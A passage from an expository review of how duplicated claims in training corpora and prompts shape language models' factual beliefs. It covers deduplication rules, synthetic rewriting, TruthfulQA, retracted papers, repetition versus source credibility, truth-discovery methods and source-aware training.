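Wang and colleagues counted copies across the whole corpus instead, and treated *N* as a setting, which they fixed at 33.3. They also reduced the number for longer passages, which are more likely to be templates or direct copies. For a passage of *L* characters, the rule is

copies kept = 1 + (*g* − 1) × (1 − *L*/512), rounded up

Passages of 512 characters or more keep one copy, and every passage keeps at least one.

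| Copies in the corpus | Kept at 150 characters | Kept at 300 characters | Kept at 512 characters or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 20 | 9 | 6 | 1 |
| 100 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 600 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

To test the rule, Wang and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model on 295 billion tokens from each version of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. They evaluated the models on eight benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), two of which, Natural Questions and TriviaQA, measure factual knowledge.

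| Treatment of the corpus | Tokens left | Average of all eight benchmarks | Average of the two factual ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further deduplication | 6.28 trillion | 51.89 | 52.3 |
| MinHash on whole documents | 1.01 trillion | 51.51 | 52.8 |
| MinHash, then one copy of each passage | 800 billion | 52.14 | 50.8 |
| MinHash, then suffix arrays | 937 billion | 52.79 | 53.4 |
| MinHash, then the adaptive rule | 905 billion | 52.90 | 53.5 |
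| Adaptive rule only | Not given | 52.92 | 52.5 |

The adaptive rule beat keeping one copy by about 0.8 points overall and 2.7 points on the factual tests. Both methods found repeats the same way, so the difference probably comes from how many copies each kept. Keeping one copy gave the lowest score on both factual tests, which fits the idea that models need some repetition to learn facts.

The advantage over suffix arrays was only about 0.1 points, too small to mean much without repeated training runs. The comparison with the original corpus is also limited, because each model was trained on only 295 billion tokens, or 4.7% of the 6.28 trillion. At that scale, a document with 20 copies would appear about once. A full training run on that corpus would involve far more repetition.

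Before comparing passages, the software replaces dates, prices and statistics with placeholders so that it can recognise templates. Two paragraphs that are identical except for a figure, such as 40% in one and 30% in the other, therefore count as copies. The software keeps the copies that come first by document number, regardless of which figure the evidence supports.

To avoid leaving small gaps in documents, the software also deletes a run of repeated text only if it is at least 100 characters long. Like the 50-token rule, this minimum would leave a single copied sentence about irrigation in place wherever the surrounding text was original.

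### Writing new texts from old ones

After cleaning a corpus, developers often give extra weight to sources they trust, such as encyclopedias. This usually increases a model's exposure to accurate statements, but any errors in those sources also get extra weight. K2-V2's training mix includes Wikipedia and a second version called Wikipedia-Extended, each about 0.9% of the total. The extended version adds short summaries of the linked pages after every article.

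If 500 articles link to a page whose summary contains a doubtful statistic, the extended version can contain that statistic 500 more times, each in a different document, even though no writer chose to repeat it. Depending on a single encyclopedia is a greater risk in languages with little text online. Penedo and colleagues found that in 1,320 of FineWeb2's 1,868 language collections, more than half of the documents came from sites related to Wikipedia or the Bible.

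Developers also use language models to rewrite documents. K2-V2's developers selected well-structured web pages, had a small model, Mistral 7B, write questions and answers about each one, and added these to the end of the page. The resulting documents contain about 950 billion words, including the original pages, and make up about 16% of the training mix. The original pages also appear elsewhere in the mix without the questions and answers.

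The developers describe their approach as conservative because the model works from existing documents instead of inventing material. To check the results, they had another model award a point for each question and answer that the page fully supported. The average score on 8,000 documents was over 95%.

That check measures faithfulness to the page. If a page says that irrigation produces 40% of the world's crops, the question "What share of the world's crops does irrigation produce?" with the answer "40%" gets the top score. The pair is derivative text, and it presents the claim as the answer to a question a user is likely to ask. Earlier experiments suggest that this is an effective way to teach a model a fact.

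Adding a rewritten copy of every document would double both the 381 supporting texts and the 20 dissenting ones in the invented corpus. The ratio would stay at 19:1, but a model would have twice as many exposures to the claim. The ratio would shift if developers rewrote only some of the documents. K2-V2's developers selected about 22% of their web pages for rewriting, using a filter based on features such as headings, lists and tables. An objection in a forum thread is probably less likely to pass such a filter than a formatted fact sheet that repeats the claim.

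Rewriting could also help correct a claim. If a page explains that a commonly cited statistic has no known source, a model can write several questions and answers about that too. Rewriting amplifies whatever pages developers select, so the result depends on whether they include the rare ones that examine the evidence.

### What benchmark scores can't settle

The case for restoring copies rests mainly on benchmark scores. These are good evidence that a model has improved at answering common questions, but they may not show whether it has also learned more canonical errors. People who write test questions often rely on the same textbooks and websites that repeat those errors. If the answer key gives the popular figure of 40%, a model that has learned that figure scores higher than one that has learned to doubt it.

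Even with a correct answer key, a few disputed claims would hardly affect the average score. Suppose one of eight benchmarks has 1,000 questions, and five of them concern popular errors. A model that got all five wrong would score 0.5 percentage points lower on that benchmark than one that got them all right, and about 0.06 points lower on the average of all eight. Wang and colleagues could not clearly separate some methods whose results differed by more than that.

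Developers' choice of benchmarks could also hide the problem. For FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues wanted tests on which scores rise steadily during training and vary little between runs. These requirements are sensible for comparing corpora with small models, but a test of popular misconceptions might not meet them, because a model's score could fall as it learned what most people say. In the FineWeb2 paper, they acknowledge that their tests don't measure bias or diversity.

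No study appears to have measured how deduplication changes a model's answers about disputed claims. A direct test would be to train models on the same corpus with different amounts of deduplication, then ask them about claims whose evidence researchers have already traced, such as the two irrigation figures. Each model would need to train on enough of the corpus to include the duplicates.

The nearest result comes from *Delusions of Large Language Models* (2025), which examines false answers that models give with high confidence. For each such answer, the training set contained an average of 27 other examples with similar questions and the same answer. When the researchers removed these examples and retrained the model, three measures of confident error fell by 62–79%. This suggests that repeated answers can make a model confidently wrong. However, the study did not test what happens when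 many sources repeat one disputed claim.

A study of medical text, *How much of an LLM-generated clinical corpus is actually new?* (2026), used a design that could be adapted to study repeated claims. The researchers trained a model on versions of a corpus with and without repeated text, using the same amount of training for each. They tested how well it recognised the names of diseases that were common, rare or absent in the corpus. They grouped the diseases by frequency, so the results can't show what happens when texts disagree.

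## What finished models show

Most of the experiments described so far used small models, invented facts or falsehoods that researchers had planted. The chatbots people use go through more steps, any of which might correct an error learned in pretraining. After pretraining, developers train a model further to answer questions helpfully and truthfully, a stage called *post-training*. Many current models also write out a chain of *reasoning* before they answer, and many can search the web.

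### Famous misconceptions

For *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a popular misconception. One example is "What happens if you crack your knuckles a lot?" They counted an answer as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so "I don't know" passed. The best model, a version of GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. The model's answers were both true and informative on 21% of the questions, compared with 87% for the person.

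Larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, a GPT-3 model with 6.7 billion parameters answered that the mirror will shatter into a million pieces, while the largest GPT-3 model answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. Lin and colleagues call such answers *imitative falsehoods* because they are false but likely given the training text. A model that predicts its training text better should produce more of them.

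The way TruthfulQA's questions were chosen may have exaggerated how much worse larger models do. Of the 817 questions, 437 were selected by discarding any that the largest GPT-3 consistently answered correctly. But larger models also did worse in other model families, which played no part in the selection. On control questions with the same form but no misconception, larger models did better.

The trend has since disappeared. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, a 2025 follow-up by the benchmark's creators, reports that the most capable models now tend to score highest. It estimates that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest model tested, was close to human level, and developers have released much stronger models since.

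Some of that success may come from clues in the answers. The follow-up introduced a version in which a model chooses between one true and one false answer. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) built a simple classifier that never saw the questions and used only six features of each answer, such as its length and number of negative words. It identified the true answer 68.9% of the time. Negative words were the most useful clue, since the right response to a myth is often "No". The researchers then removed the pairs with the strongest clues, which left 476 of 790 and cut the classifier's accuracy to 52.2%. These results don't show how much chatbots rely on such clues.

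A high score on TruthfulQA is also little evidence of how a model handles claims that people rarely challenge. Someone must already know that a belief is a misconception to write a question about it. Lin and colleagues supplied a source, often a Wikipedia page, for the correct answer to every question, so the correction could have been in a model's pretraining data. The questions have been online since 2021, and *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) notes evidence that they have entered training data. Developers may also use TruthfulQA, or questions like it, to guide post-training.

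The wording of the questions probably helps too. "Does cracking your knuckles cause arthritis?" is a typical headline for an article that debunks the idea, so a model that has learned this pattern will tend to give a correction. "How much of the world's biodiversity is on Indigenous land?" isn't associated with debunking, and before 2024 almost any text that answered it would have given the figure as 80%.

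### Myths in psychology and autism

Tests in particular fields give similar results. *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths* (2025) used statements from a book of fifty popular myths, such as the claim that handwriting reveals personality. The models did better than people. The researchers point out that training text probably contains both the myths and their refutations.

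*When Machines Get It Wrong* (2026) reports the opposite for autism. On 28 statements, people answered wrongly 36.2% of the time and the models 44.8%. GPT-4, the most accurate model, was wrong 41.6% of the time. The models did better than people on widely debunked myths, such as the claim that screen use causes autism. They did worse on myths about autistic people's social, emotional and educational abilities, such as the claim that autistic people have no empathy.

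This fits the idea that models depend on published corrections. But about a fifth of the human participants had a close relationship with an autistic person, which may have taught them things that few texts explain. Newer models might also do better than GPT-4.

### Which papers models recommend

Models reproduce the concentration of citations in their training text, and may add to it. Algaba, Holst and colleagues (2025), in *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?*, gave GPT-4o the title, authors, journal, year and abstract of 10,000 papers. They asked it to suggest, without a search engine, as many references for each paper as the paper had, 274,951 in total.

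Only 116,939 of the suggestions, or about 43%, matched a real publication in their database. About 90% of these were in the top 10% by citations for their field and year, and over 60% were in the top 1%, more than twice the rate among the references the human authors chose. The suggestions were about as relevant to each paper's subject as the authors' own references.

Part of this difference could arise because models reproduce references to famous papers more accurately. If GPT-4o got an obscure paper's title wrong, the suggestion would count as nonexistent and drop out of the comparison. To check for this, Algaba and colleagues compared the suggestions that matched real papers with an equal number of each paper's own most cited references. The suggestions still had more citations.

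An author who accepts these suggestions adds to the citation counts of papers that are already famous. If a canonical claim comes from one of those papers, the author may also repeat the claim, and a later model may train on the author's text.

### Retracted papers

Retractions are a useful test because they are recorded, dated corrections. The test should be easy when the paper is famous, since news of its retraction has probably spread more widely than most corrections.

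*Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?* (Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o mini on 217 papers that had received a lot of attention online. Journals had retracted most of them, and the rest had corrections or faced public doubts. The researchers gave the model each title and abstract 30 times and asked it to assess the quality of the research. None of the 6,510 assessments mentioned a retraction or a relevant error, and 73% of the papers received an average score between "internationally excellent" and "world leading".

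They then took 61 claims from the retracted papers and asked the model ten times whether each was true. They left out papers that journals had retracted only for duplication or ethical violations, because those reasons don't undermine the findings.

| GPT-4o mini's answer | Share of 610 answers |
|---|---|
| True or probably true | 43.8% |
| Consistent with research | 9.5% |
| Partly true | 13.0% |
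| Debated or uncertain | 11.0% |
| Not established or not supported | 21.6% |
| False | 1.1% |

About two-thirds of the answers were at least partly favourable. For example, the model endorsed the claim that *Acinonyx kurteni* is the earliest known cheetah. The only fossil of this species was a forgery, and the paper that made the claim was retracted in 2012.

However, a claim from a retracted paper can still be true, and the researchers did not test claims from papers that had not been retracted. A model that agreed with two-thirds of all scientific-sounding statements would have produced similar results.

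Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, directly asked three models without web access whether 161 prominent papers had been retracted. All of them had been, at least nine months before the models' training data ended. GPT OSS 120B recognised 18% of the retractions, Gemma 3 27B 16% and DeepSeek R1 70B 12%.

The models did have some information about retractions. All three recognised the same 14, when fewer than one would be expected by chance. They raised only 55 false alarms in about 49,000 usable answers about other papers. But when they correctly identified a retraction, they often got its details wrong. Thelwall suggests that a model may forget the news of a retraction or store it in a way that the paper's title and abstract don't retrieve.

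Another test suggests that chatbots may rely partly on an author's reputation when judging whether a paper was retracted. According to Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* (2025), Konradin Metze and colleagues gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 publications. The list included 50 retracted papers and 50 valid ones by Joachim Boldt, the researcher with the most retractions on record, as well as papers by other people named J. Boldt. On average, the chatbots found fewer than half of the retracted papers. They also wrongly flagged almost 18% of Boldt's valid papers as retracted, but only about 4.5% of the other authors' papers, so they seem to have associated retraction with Boldt more reliably than with particular papers.

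### Failed replications

Failed replications would be a harder test, because the original paper carries no notice and most later papers don't mention the failure. No study seems to have examined model outputs about well-known findings that failed to replicate. *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (2025) comes closest, but it uses models as simulated participants in psychology experiments. If the simulated participants don't show the published effect, the original study may be worth rechecking.

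That method can't show whether a model treats a finding as true. A model might respond like a typical participant in an experiment on self-control but describe ego depletion as established when asked. It might also reproduce a famous result because descriptions of the experiment appeared many times in its training data.

### Repetition against credibility

Repetition can also occur in a finished model's prompt, for example when several search results make the same claim. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert tested how 13 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters weigh repetition against source credibility. They used facts about invented people, places and organisations, so the models could not have learned the answers in training.

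Each prompt contained two tables that disagreed about one detail, such as a person's nationality, followed by a question with two possible answers. The researchers first showed the tables without sources, then added an invented source to each. They measured the effect as

shift = P(answer A with sources) − P(answer A without sources)

If a model gave A a probability of 50% without sources and 60% when a government agency supported A and a social media user supported B, the shift would be 10 percentage points. The researchers used every pair of tables in both orders, because models can favour whichever comes first.

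Most models preferred government agencies to newspapers, and both to individuals and social media users. They also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. Even with "Can't be answered" as a third option, most models still usually chose one of the other two.

The researchers then tested a government agency's version of a claim against one from social media, the weakest kind of source, and gave the social media version extra support in three ways.

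| Extra support for the social media version | Average change, in points |
|---|---|
| The same user's table appears twice | 30.04 |
| Two users each have a separate, identical table | 33.90 |
| Two users share one table | 6.17 |

In the first two cases, every model switched to the social media version. In the third, the models kept their preference for the government. The second copy of the table therefore mattered far more than the second source. Models usually preferred repeated information, even with no source attached, to information that appeared once with a source.

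People can also give copies too much weight, although participants in the experiments by Yousif and colleagues discounted copied eyewitness reports. Schuster and colleagues tested only one kind of question, so we can't tell from their results whether models would make a similar distinction.

They compare their finding with the illusory truth effect, which Hasher and colleagues reported in 1977. Later experiments found that one repetition is enough to make a statement seem more accurate, whether it is true or false. In 1992, Begg and colleagues found that repetition can even outweigh the credibility of the source. The comparison is loose, because people in these studies rate statements they have encountered before, while the models chose between two answers with all the text in their context.

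Models can also react oddly to a source when nothing contradicts it. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar, 2026) tested seven models on true and false claims with real and invented citations added. Averaged over both kinds of claim, adding any citation increased errors in every model. Adding an invented citation to a true claim raised the error rate by 3 to 22 points, which suggests that the citation sometimes led a model to reject the claim. The journal's prestige made almost no difference.

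### Training a model to discount copies

Instructions in the prompt were usually not enough, so Schuster and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B, one of the smaller models, to give the same answer whether or not a table appeared twice.

They kept an unchanged copy of the model as a "teacher" and recorded its answer probabilities for prompts with no repetition. They then trained the "student" to match those probabilities in two situations:

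loss = 0.2 × (difference without repetition) + 0.8 × (difference with repetition)

The first term preserves the student's existing preferences between sources, and the second penalises it for changing its answer when a table is repeated. The "difference" is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another.

The researchers trained the student on newspapers and individuals, then tested it on government agencies and social media users, with a prompt that told it to consider credibility. In contests between a government agency and a table with no source, the effect of repetition fell by 79.2%, from 45.9 points to 9.55. The student kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government agency. In contests between a government agency and a social media user, the effect of repetition fell from 33.2 points to 7.2.

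This is encouraging, but the repeated tables were exact copies, which simple deduplication could have removed. Web pages mostly paraphrase the canonical claims they repeat. Training a model to discount agreement could also make it undervalue real confirmation. After fine-tuning, the model treated two users with separate tables more like two users sharing one table. That makes sense if one user copied the other, but not if they investigated independently.

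### Copies in a prompt and copies in training

These experiments are only indirect evidence about pretraining. A model's weights stay fixed while it reads a prompt, and it can compare both copies of a claim before it answers. In pretraining, the copies may be billions of tokens apart, and the model partly forgets each one before the next arrives.

The preference for repetition in a prompt could also have a separate cause. Within a document, a phrase that has already appeared twice, such as a company's name or a song's chorus, is often likely to appear again. A model that learns this pattern will predict text better, and may then favour whatever a prompt repeats, even if duplicates in its training data had no special effect on its beliefs.

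Conversely, a model that learned to ignore duplicate tables in a prompt could still assert the 80% biodiversity figure, because its fine-tuning data contained nothing about biodiversity.

### What reasoning adds

Reasoning helps most when a model is given two conflicting answers. *The SMeL Test* gave models invented facts in documents written to resemble particular sources, from *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to fan fiction. The prompts told the models to ignore untrustworthy documents. In one task, two sources contradicted each other. In another, the model wrote a factual summary using both. In a third, the only relevant document was unreliable, so the right response was "I don't know".

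The table shows how often four models failed when the unreliable source was fan fiction. GPT-4o is the only one that does not reason before it answers.

| Task | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o4-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between *Britannica* and fan fiction | 24.3% | 6.7% | 2.3% | 2.8% |
| Write a summary from both | 29.5% | 6.7% | 33.5% | 48.7% |
| Ignore fan fiction when it is the only source | 99.8% | 71.3% | 96.7% | 99.8% |

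The reasoning models made far fewer mistakes when sources disagreed. But two of them did worse than GPT-4o on the summary, and all of them usually repeated the fan fiction when it contained the only answer. Canonical claims that hardly anyone disputes resemble this last case.

The models could identify the more reliable sources when asked directly, but did not always apply that judgment. In one example, Gemini noted early in its reasoning that fan fiction was not a factual source, then included a grant programme from the story in its summary. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

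Reasoning also can't supply a correction that a model can't recall. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, recognised the fewest retractions of the three models Thelwall tested. Longer reasoning hardly weakened the false beliefs that Slocum and colleagues had implanted.

### Later training and web search

The best evidence for the effect of post-training comes from comparing *base models*, which have had only pretraining, with chat models. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* reports that base models score well below chat models that are equally good at general knowledge and mathematics. Post-training therefore seems to make models more truthful without necessarily giving them more knowledge. Larger base models also score higher than smaller ones, so some of the improvement since 2021 must come from pretraining.

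Post-training may work best for subjects that developers already worry about. In Thelwall and colleagues' study, GPT-4o mini's answers consistently expressed doubt about only five of the 61 retracted claims, and three of those were about COVID-19. OpenAI may have trained it to answer cautiously about the pandemic, or its training data may have included many corrections. Developers have less reason to train a model to be cautious about subjects such as irrigation statistics.

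Search can help with any subject if it finds a correction online. Models respond to a retraction when it is in their input. Thelwall and colleagues accidentally gave GPT-4o mini two retraction notices in place of abstracts, and it rated those papers 1.01 and 1.13 on a scale with a maximum of 4. Three articles in Thelwall's comparison set had "RETRACTED" in the title, and when given the full text, the models recognised this in eight of nine attempts.

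But a model may still give a one-sided answer when its search results disagree. In *ConflictScore*, Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) gave three models web pages with opposing answers to 100 contentious questions. About half of the individual claims in the models' responses stated only one side of a point on which the pages disagreed. Asking the models for balance barely reduced this share, which fell from 51% to 50% for GPT-5.4 mini. In a separate test, telling a model where its sources conflicted did make its answers to TruthfulQA questions more truthful.

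For many canonical claims, the search results may not conflict. With 348 documents repeating the 80% biodiversity figure and two questioning it, a search that returned ten of them at random would have about a 6% chance of including an objection. Since 2024, a search might also find the article by Fernández-Llamazares and colleagues.

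## Weighing claims by independent evidence instead of by count

Ten search results with the same figure would mislead people less if the search system detected that all ten took it from one report, and repeated claims in a training corpus pose the same problem. To weigh claims by their evidence, developers would have to recognise a claim in different wordings, trace each statement of it to its source, and give less weight to statements that share a source.

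In the invented corpus of 1,000 texts, 980 repeat an answer from one study and 20 use two other studies to dispute it. Suppose developers weight each text's loss on the claim so that every study has the same total weight. The ideal probability for the popular answer then falls from 98% to 33%. But if the weights add up to 1,000, each popular text has a weight of 0.34 and each dissenting text a weight of 33. Training would treat the dissenting sentences roughly as if each appeared 33 times, so the model might memorise their wording. Studies also differ in size and quality, so weighting them equally would only be a starting point.

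### Detecting copying from shared mistakes

Many claims appear without a source, so the source has to be inferred. *Truth discovery* is a branch of database research on how to work out which of several conflicting statements is true, usually without known answers to check against. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009), in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, developed a version that uses shared mistakes to look for copying, as Simkin and Roychowdhury's work on misprints does.

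Suppose an independent source gives a wrong value 20% of the time (*ε* = 0.2), each question has 50 equally likely wrong values (*n* = 50), and a copier takes any given value from the other source 80% of the time (*c* = 0.8).

| What two sources give | Probability if independent | Probability if one copies the other | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same true value | (1 − *ε*)² = 0.64 | *c*(1 − *ε*) + (1 − *c*)(1 − *ε*)² = 0.768 | 1.2 |
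| The same false value | *ε*² / *n* = 0.0008 | *cε* + (1 − *c*)*ε*² / *n* = 0.160 | about 200 |
| Different values | 0.359 | (1 − *c*) × 0.359 = 0.072 | 0.2 |

Two independent sources rarely share a false value, because both must be wrong and make the same one of 50 possible errors. A copier shares a false value whenever it copies one. Two sources are therefore about 200 times as likely to share a false value when one copies the other as when they are independent, but only 1.2 times as likely to share a true value.

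Dong and colleagues start with a 20% chance that two sources are dependent, or odds of 1 to 4, and multiply those odds by the ratio for each value. The table shows the result for three pairs of sources that each agree on eight of ten facts.

| Shared true values | Shared false values | Different values | Probability of copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 2 | 4% |
| 7 | 1 | 2 | 88% |
| 6 | 2 | 2 | 99.9% |

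This calculation requires knowing which values are false, which is what the method is supposed to find out. It therefore works in rounds:

1. Give every source the same starting accuracy, such as 80%.
2. Calculate the probability of copying for each pair of sources. If the values they share are much more or less accurate than one source's values overall, that source is more likely to be the copier.
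3. Discount the copied votes. The first source for a value counts in full. For each later source, multiply its vote by 1 − *c* × P(copying) for every source already counted.
4. Multiply each vote by ln(*nA* / (1 − *A*)), where *A* is the source's estimated accuracy, and add up the votes for each value. With 50 false values, a source that is right 80% of the time has a score of 5.3, and one that is right half the time has 3.9.
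5. Convert the totals to probabilities, set each source's accuracy to the average probability of its values, and return to step 2 until the accuracies settle.

If copying is certain and *c* is 0.8, the second source adds 0.2 of a vote, the third adds 0.04, and the total stays at or below 1.25 votes no matter how many copies there are. Copies keep some weight because a copier may have checked or independently found some of its values.

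Dong and colleagues illustrate the method with five sources that list the employers of five researchers. Source 4 copied source 3 exactly, and source 5 copied it with one new error. A majority vote gets three of the five employers wrong.

| Source | True accuracy | Estimate after round 1 | Estimate after round 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 52% | 97% |
| 2 | 60% | 42% | 61% |
| 3 | 40% | 53% | 40% |
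| 4 | 40% | 53% | 40% |
| 5 | 20% | 53% | 21% |

After the first round, the method still rates the three bad sources slightly above the perfect one. By the fourth round, it identifies all five employers correctly.

The researchers also tested the method on lists of authors for 1,263 computer science books from 877 online bookshops, and checked 100 of the results against the book covers. Majority voting got 71 right. Weighting bookshops by accuracy raised this to 79, discounting copies raised it to 83, and doing both raised it to 87. A majority vote among only the ten bookshops that others seemed to copy most was right just 58% of the time. *Data Fusion* (2015), a later account of the method, notes that a source's authority, as measured by the links to it, is not directly related to its accuracy.

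Applying this to a training corpus would be much harder. The bookshop data came as a table with one answer per book, whereas web pages contain claims in ordinary prose. The number of pairs also grows quickly, from about 384,000 for the 877 bookshops to about 500 billion for a million websites.

### When most sources share the error

If nearly every source repeats the same error, the method will classify it as true. Sharing that error will then count only as weak evidence of copying, just as sharing a true value does. This would probably happen with the 80% biodiversity figure, because hardly any documents give a different one. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) points out the related weakness that shared mistakes can't reveal copying from a good source.

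The ratio of 200 also requires many equally likely wrong answers. If everyone who gets a question wrong gives the same wrong answer, such as an outdated figure, the ratio falls to about 4. Dong and colleagues describe an extension for cases where some false values are more common than others.

They also tested deliberate falsification by adding sources that all gave the same false value for one item to a simulation with 25 ordinary sources. Even 1,000 falsifiers failed if they copied everything from a source that was wrong half the time. But four succeeded when the original falsifier was right about everything else and the others copied 80% of its remaining values. A reliable encyclopedia with one famous mistake could have a similar effect without anyone intending it.

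Berti-Equille (2026), in *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?*, returned to the problem with 13 AI agents built on five language models. The six agents using Llama 3.2 answered 43–49% of questions correctly on MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, and the four using Qwen 2.5 answered 76–83% correctly. A majority vote scored 62.4%, and two versions of the 2009 method scored 57.0% and 53.0%, but neither difference from the majority vote was statistically significant. Methods that reward agreement tended to rate the large but less accurate Llama group as reliable.

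Dividing each agent's vote by the number of agents built on the same model, which requires knowing their provenance, helped more and raised the score to 71.7%. But discounting a group discards good evidence if the group is right. In random subsets of the agents where the largest group was also the most accurate, a version of this rule did worse than majority voting 84% of the time. Berti-Equille found no way to tell whether discounting would help or hurt without knowing some answers. With 20 known answers, choosing the best agent scored 80.5%, compared with 71.1% for the discounted vote. This suggests that checking a small sample of repeated claims against the original evidence could help more than a better formula for counting them.

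### Copies in the news

Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, tested whether removing copies could protect a model that keeps learning from news. In their system, one language model, the judge, decides which claims another model should train on. In an initial test with false claims about invented people, the judge phi4 accepted 21% after reading one report and 90% after reading three identical reports from different outlets.

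The researchers then grouped reports that appeared to copy one another into chains and showed the judge only the earliest report from each chain. They tested this by inserting claims into 15,084 real news articles.

| What the judge saw | False claims phi4 accepted | False claims Llama 3.2 accepted |
|---|---|---|
| All reports | 57–67% | 56–62% |
| One report per chain, claims spread by copying | 9% | 7% |
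| One report per chain, claims spread by rewriting | 14% | 9% |
| One report per chain, rewrites with invented details | 34% | 25% |

The share of true claims accepted fell by 2.4 percentage points for phi4 and 10 for Llama 3.2. In a separate simulation, a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on the claims that phi4 had accepted. It learned 83% of the false claims about invented people, but showing phi4 one report per chain cut this to 51%.

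Counting chains without a judge worked badly. The near-duplicate software caught 92% of edited reprints, so it had a 57% chance of missing at least one of ten (1 − 0.92^10). Each reprint it missed looked like a new source. A rule that accepted any claim with two chains therefore let through 57% of the copied falsehoods. It also rejected the half of the true claims that had only one source.

Labeling reports as copies can make a model reject true claims along with false ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 64% of false claims after one report, but none after three copies with a note that they were reprints of one story. With that note, it also rejected all the true claims. Metales and colleagues conclude that it treated the note as a warning instead of counting the copies as one source. Their method also does not protect against sources that make the same false claim without copying one another's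 text.

### Recognising the same claim

Near-duplicate software caught none of the reports that language models had rewritten. Metales and colleagues therefore measured what share of the names, numbers, dates and quotations in a later report were missing from an earlier one. They counted the later report as a copy if the share was below 40%. The test caught 91% of phi4's rewrites and wrongly flagged one of 100 pairs of independent reports.

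But the test caught only 17% of the 63 pairs in which journalists had worked from the same source, because journalists usually add details of their own. Canonical claims pose the same problem, since a columnist can put a borrowed statistic in an otherwise original article. The test can also mistake a contradiction for a copy, because a report that a minister confirmed something and a report that the minister denied it may contain all the same names.

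Comparing individual claims would be more precise. The embedding check in *DecomposeRL* treats two claims as duplicates if their embeddings have a similarity of at least 0.70, where 1 means they point in the same direction. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) describes a stricter method for removing test questions that overlap with training questions. It finds up to ten similar training questions for each test question, then asks a 72-billion-parameter language model whether any pair is about exactly the same fact. Two questions about different properties of the same person don't count as a match.

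Doing that for a whole corpus would take a lot of compute. If each of Olmo 3's 3.15 billion web pages contained ten claims, and each claim had ten possible matches, a model would have to judge up to 315 billion pairs.

Developers would also have to decide how much two claims can differ and still count as one. Different texts may state that irrigation produces "40% of food", "up to 40% of food" or "40% of grain". If the software merges them and keeps only the first, it may discard the qualified version. If it keeps them separate, a claim that changed as people copied it will look like several findings.

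### Attaching sources to training text

Another approach leaves the repeated text in place and tells the model where each document came from. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) taught a model to cite its training documents from memory. They wrote 100,000 short documents about invented people, each with an identifier. They continued pretraining a 1.1-billion-parameter model on all the documents, then fine-tuned it on questions about half of them, with each answer followed by the identifier of its source document.

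The researchers tested the model on questions about the other half. When the identifier followed every sentence in pretraining, the model answered 88.8% of these questions correctly, compared with 80.9% for a model trained without identifiers. When it answered correctly, its first choice of document was right 47.3% of the time. Repeating the identifier after every sentence increased the number of training tokens by about 80%. Placing it only once, at the start or end of a document, worked poorly unless the model also learned to recite the rest of the document before citing it. Training also required versions of each document with the sentences in a different order.

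Each fact came from only one original document, so the experiment can't show which source a model would cite for a claim that appears in hundreds of documents. The model might well cite a derivative text, and the citation would accurately identify a place where the claim appeared in its training data.

*Cite Pretrain* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extended this work to Wikipedia, ordinary web pages and scientific papers, using models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. Its method of linking facts to identifiers improved citation precision by up to 30.2 percentage points over a simpler method. Performance was still improving when the additional training text reached 16 times the size of the original.

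Putting a web address before each document takes less work, and researchers have tested it in pretraining from scratch. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, a model with 1.6 billion parameters averaged 56.7% on ten benchmarks after training on 160 billion tokens with addresses. A standard model averaged 55.7% after training on the same amount of text and needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%. On TruthfulQA, the model trained with addresses scored 38.5%, compared with 35.2% for the standard model. But the standard model reached 37.8% with 240 billion tokens, and the researchers trained each model only once, so the results are weak evidence that addresses help a model resist popular errors.

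Users could influence the answers by choosing which address to put before a question. The model scored 60.9% on a test of common sense when a trivia site's address came before each question, and 53.6% when an anonymous message board's address did.

Later studies found similar benefits. In *Beyond URLs* (2025), models trained with either web addresses or detailed quality scores needed 60 billion tokens to match a standard model trained on 100 billion, but combining the two brought no further gain. *MAPLE* (2026) reports a modest but consistent benefit from keeping the provenance of news articles, most of which probably comes from the web address. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a released model that was pretrained with each document's type, language, subject area and source placed before its text.

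But a web address identifies a claim's publisher, not the evidence for it. If a hundred websites repeat one press release, the copies will have a hundred different addresses. To show a model that the claim has one origin, developers would need to label each copy with the press release it came from.

### Learning which sources to trust

The tag experiments by Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that a model might use source labels to learn which sources are usually right. The researchers also tested imperfect tags, one right 95% of the time and the other wrong 95% of the time. The model relied more on false statements with the first tag than on true statements with the second.

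The preference for the more reliable tag appeared in several existing models and, weakly, in a small model trained from scratch on a number puzzle. The researchers call their datasets toy data and say someone should repeat the work with real training text.

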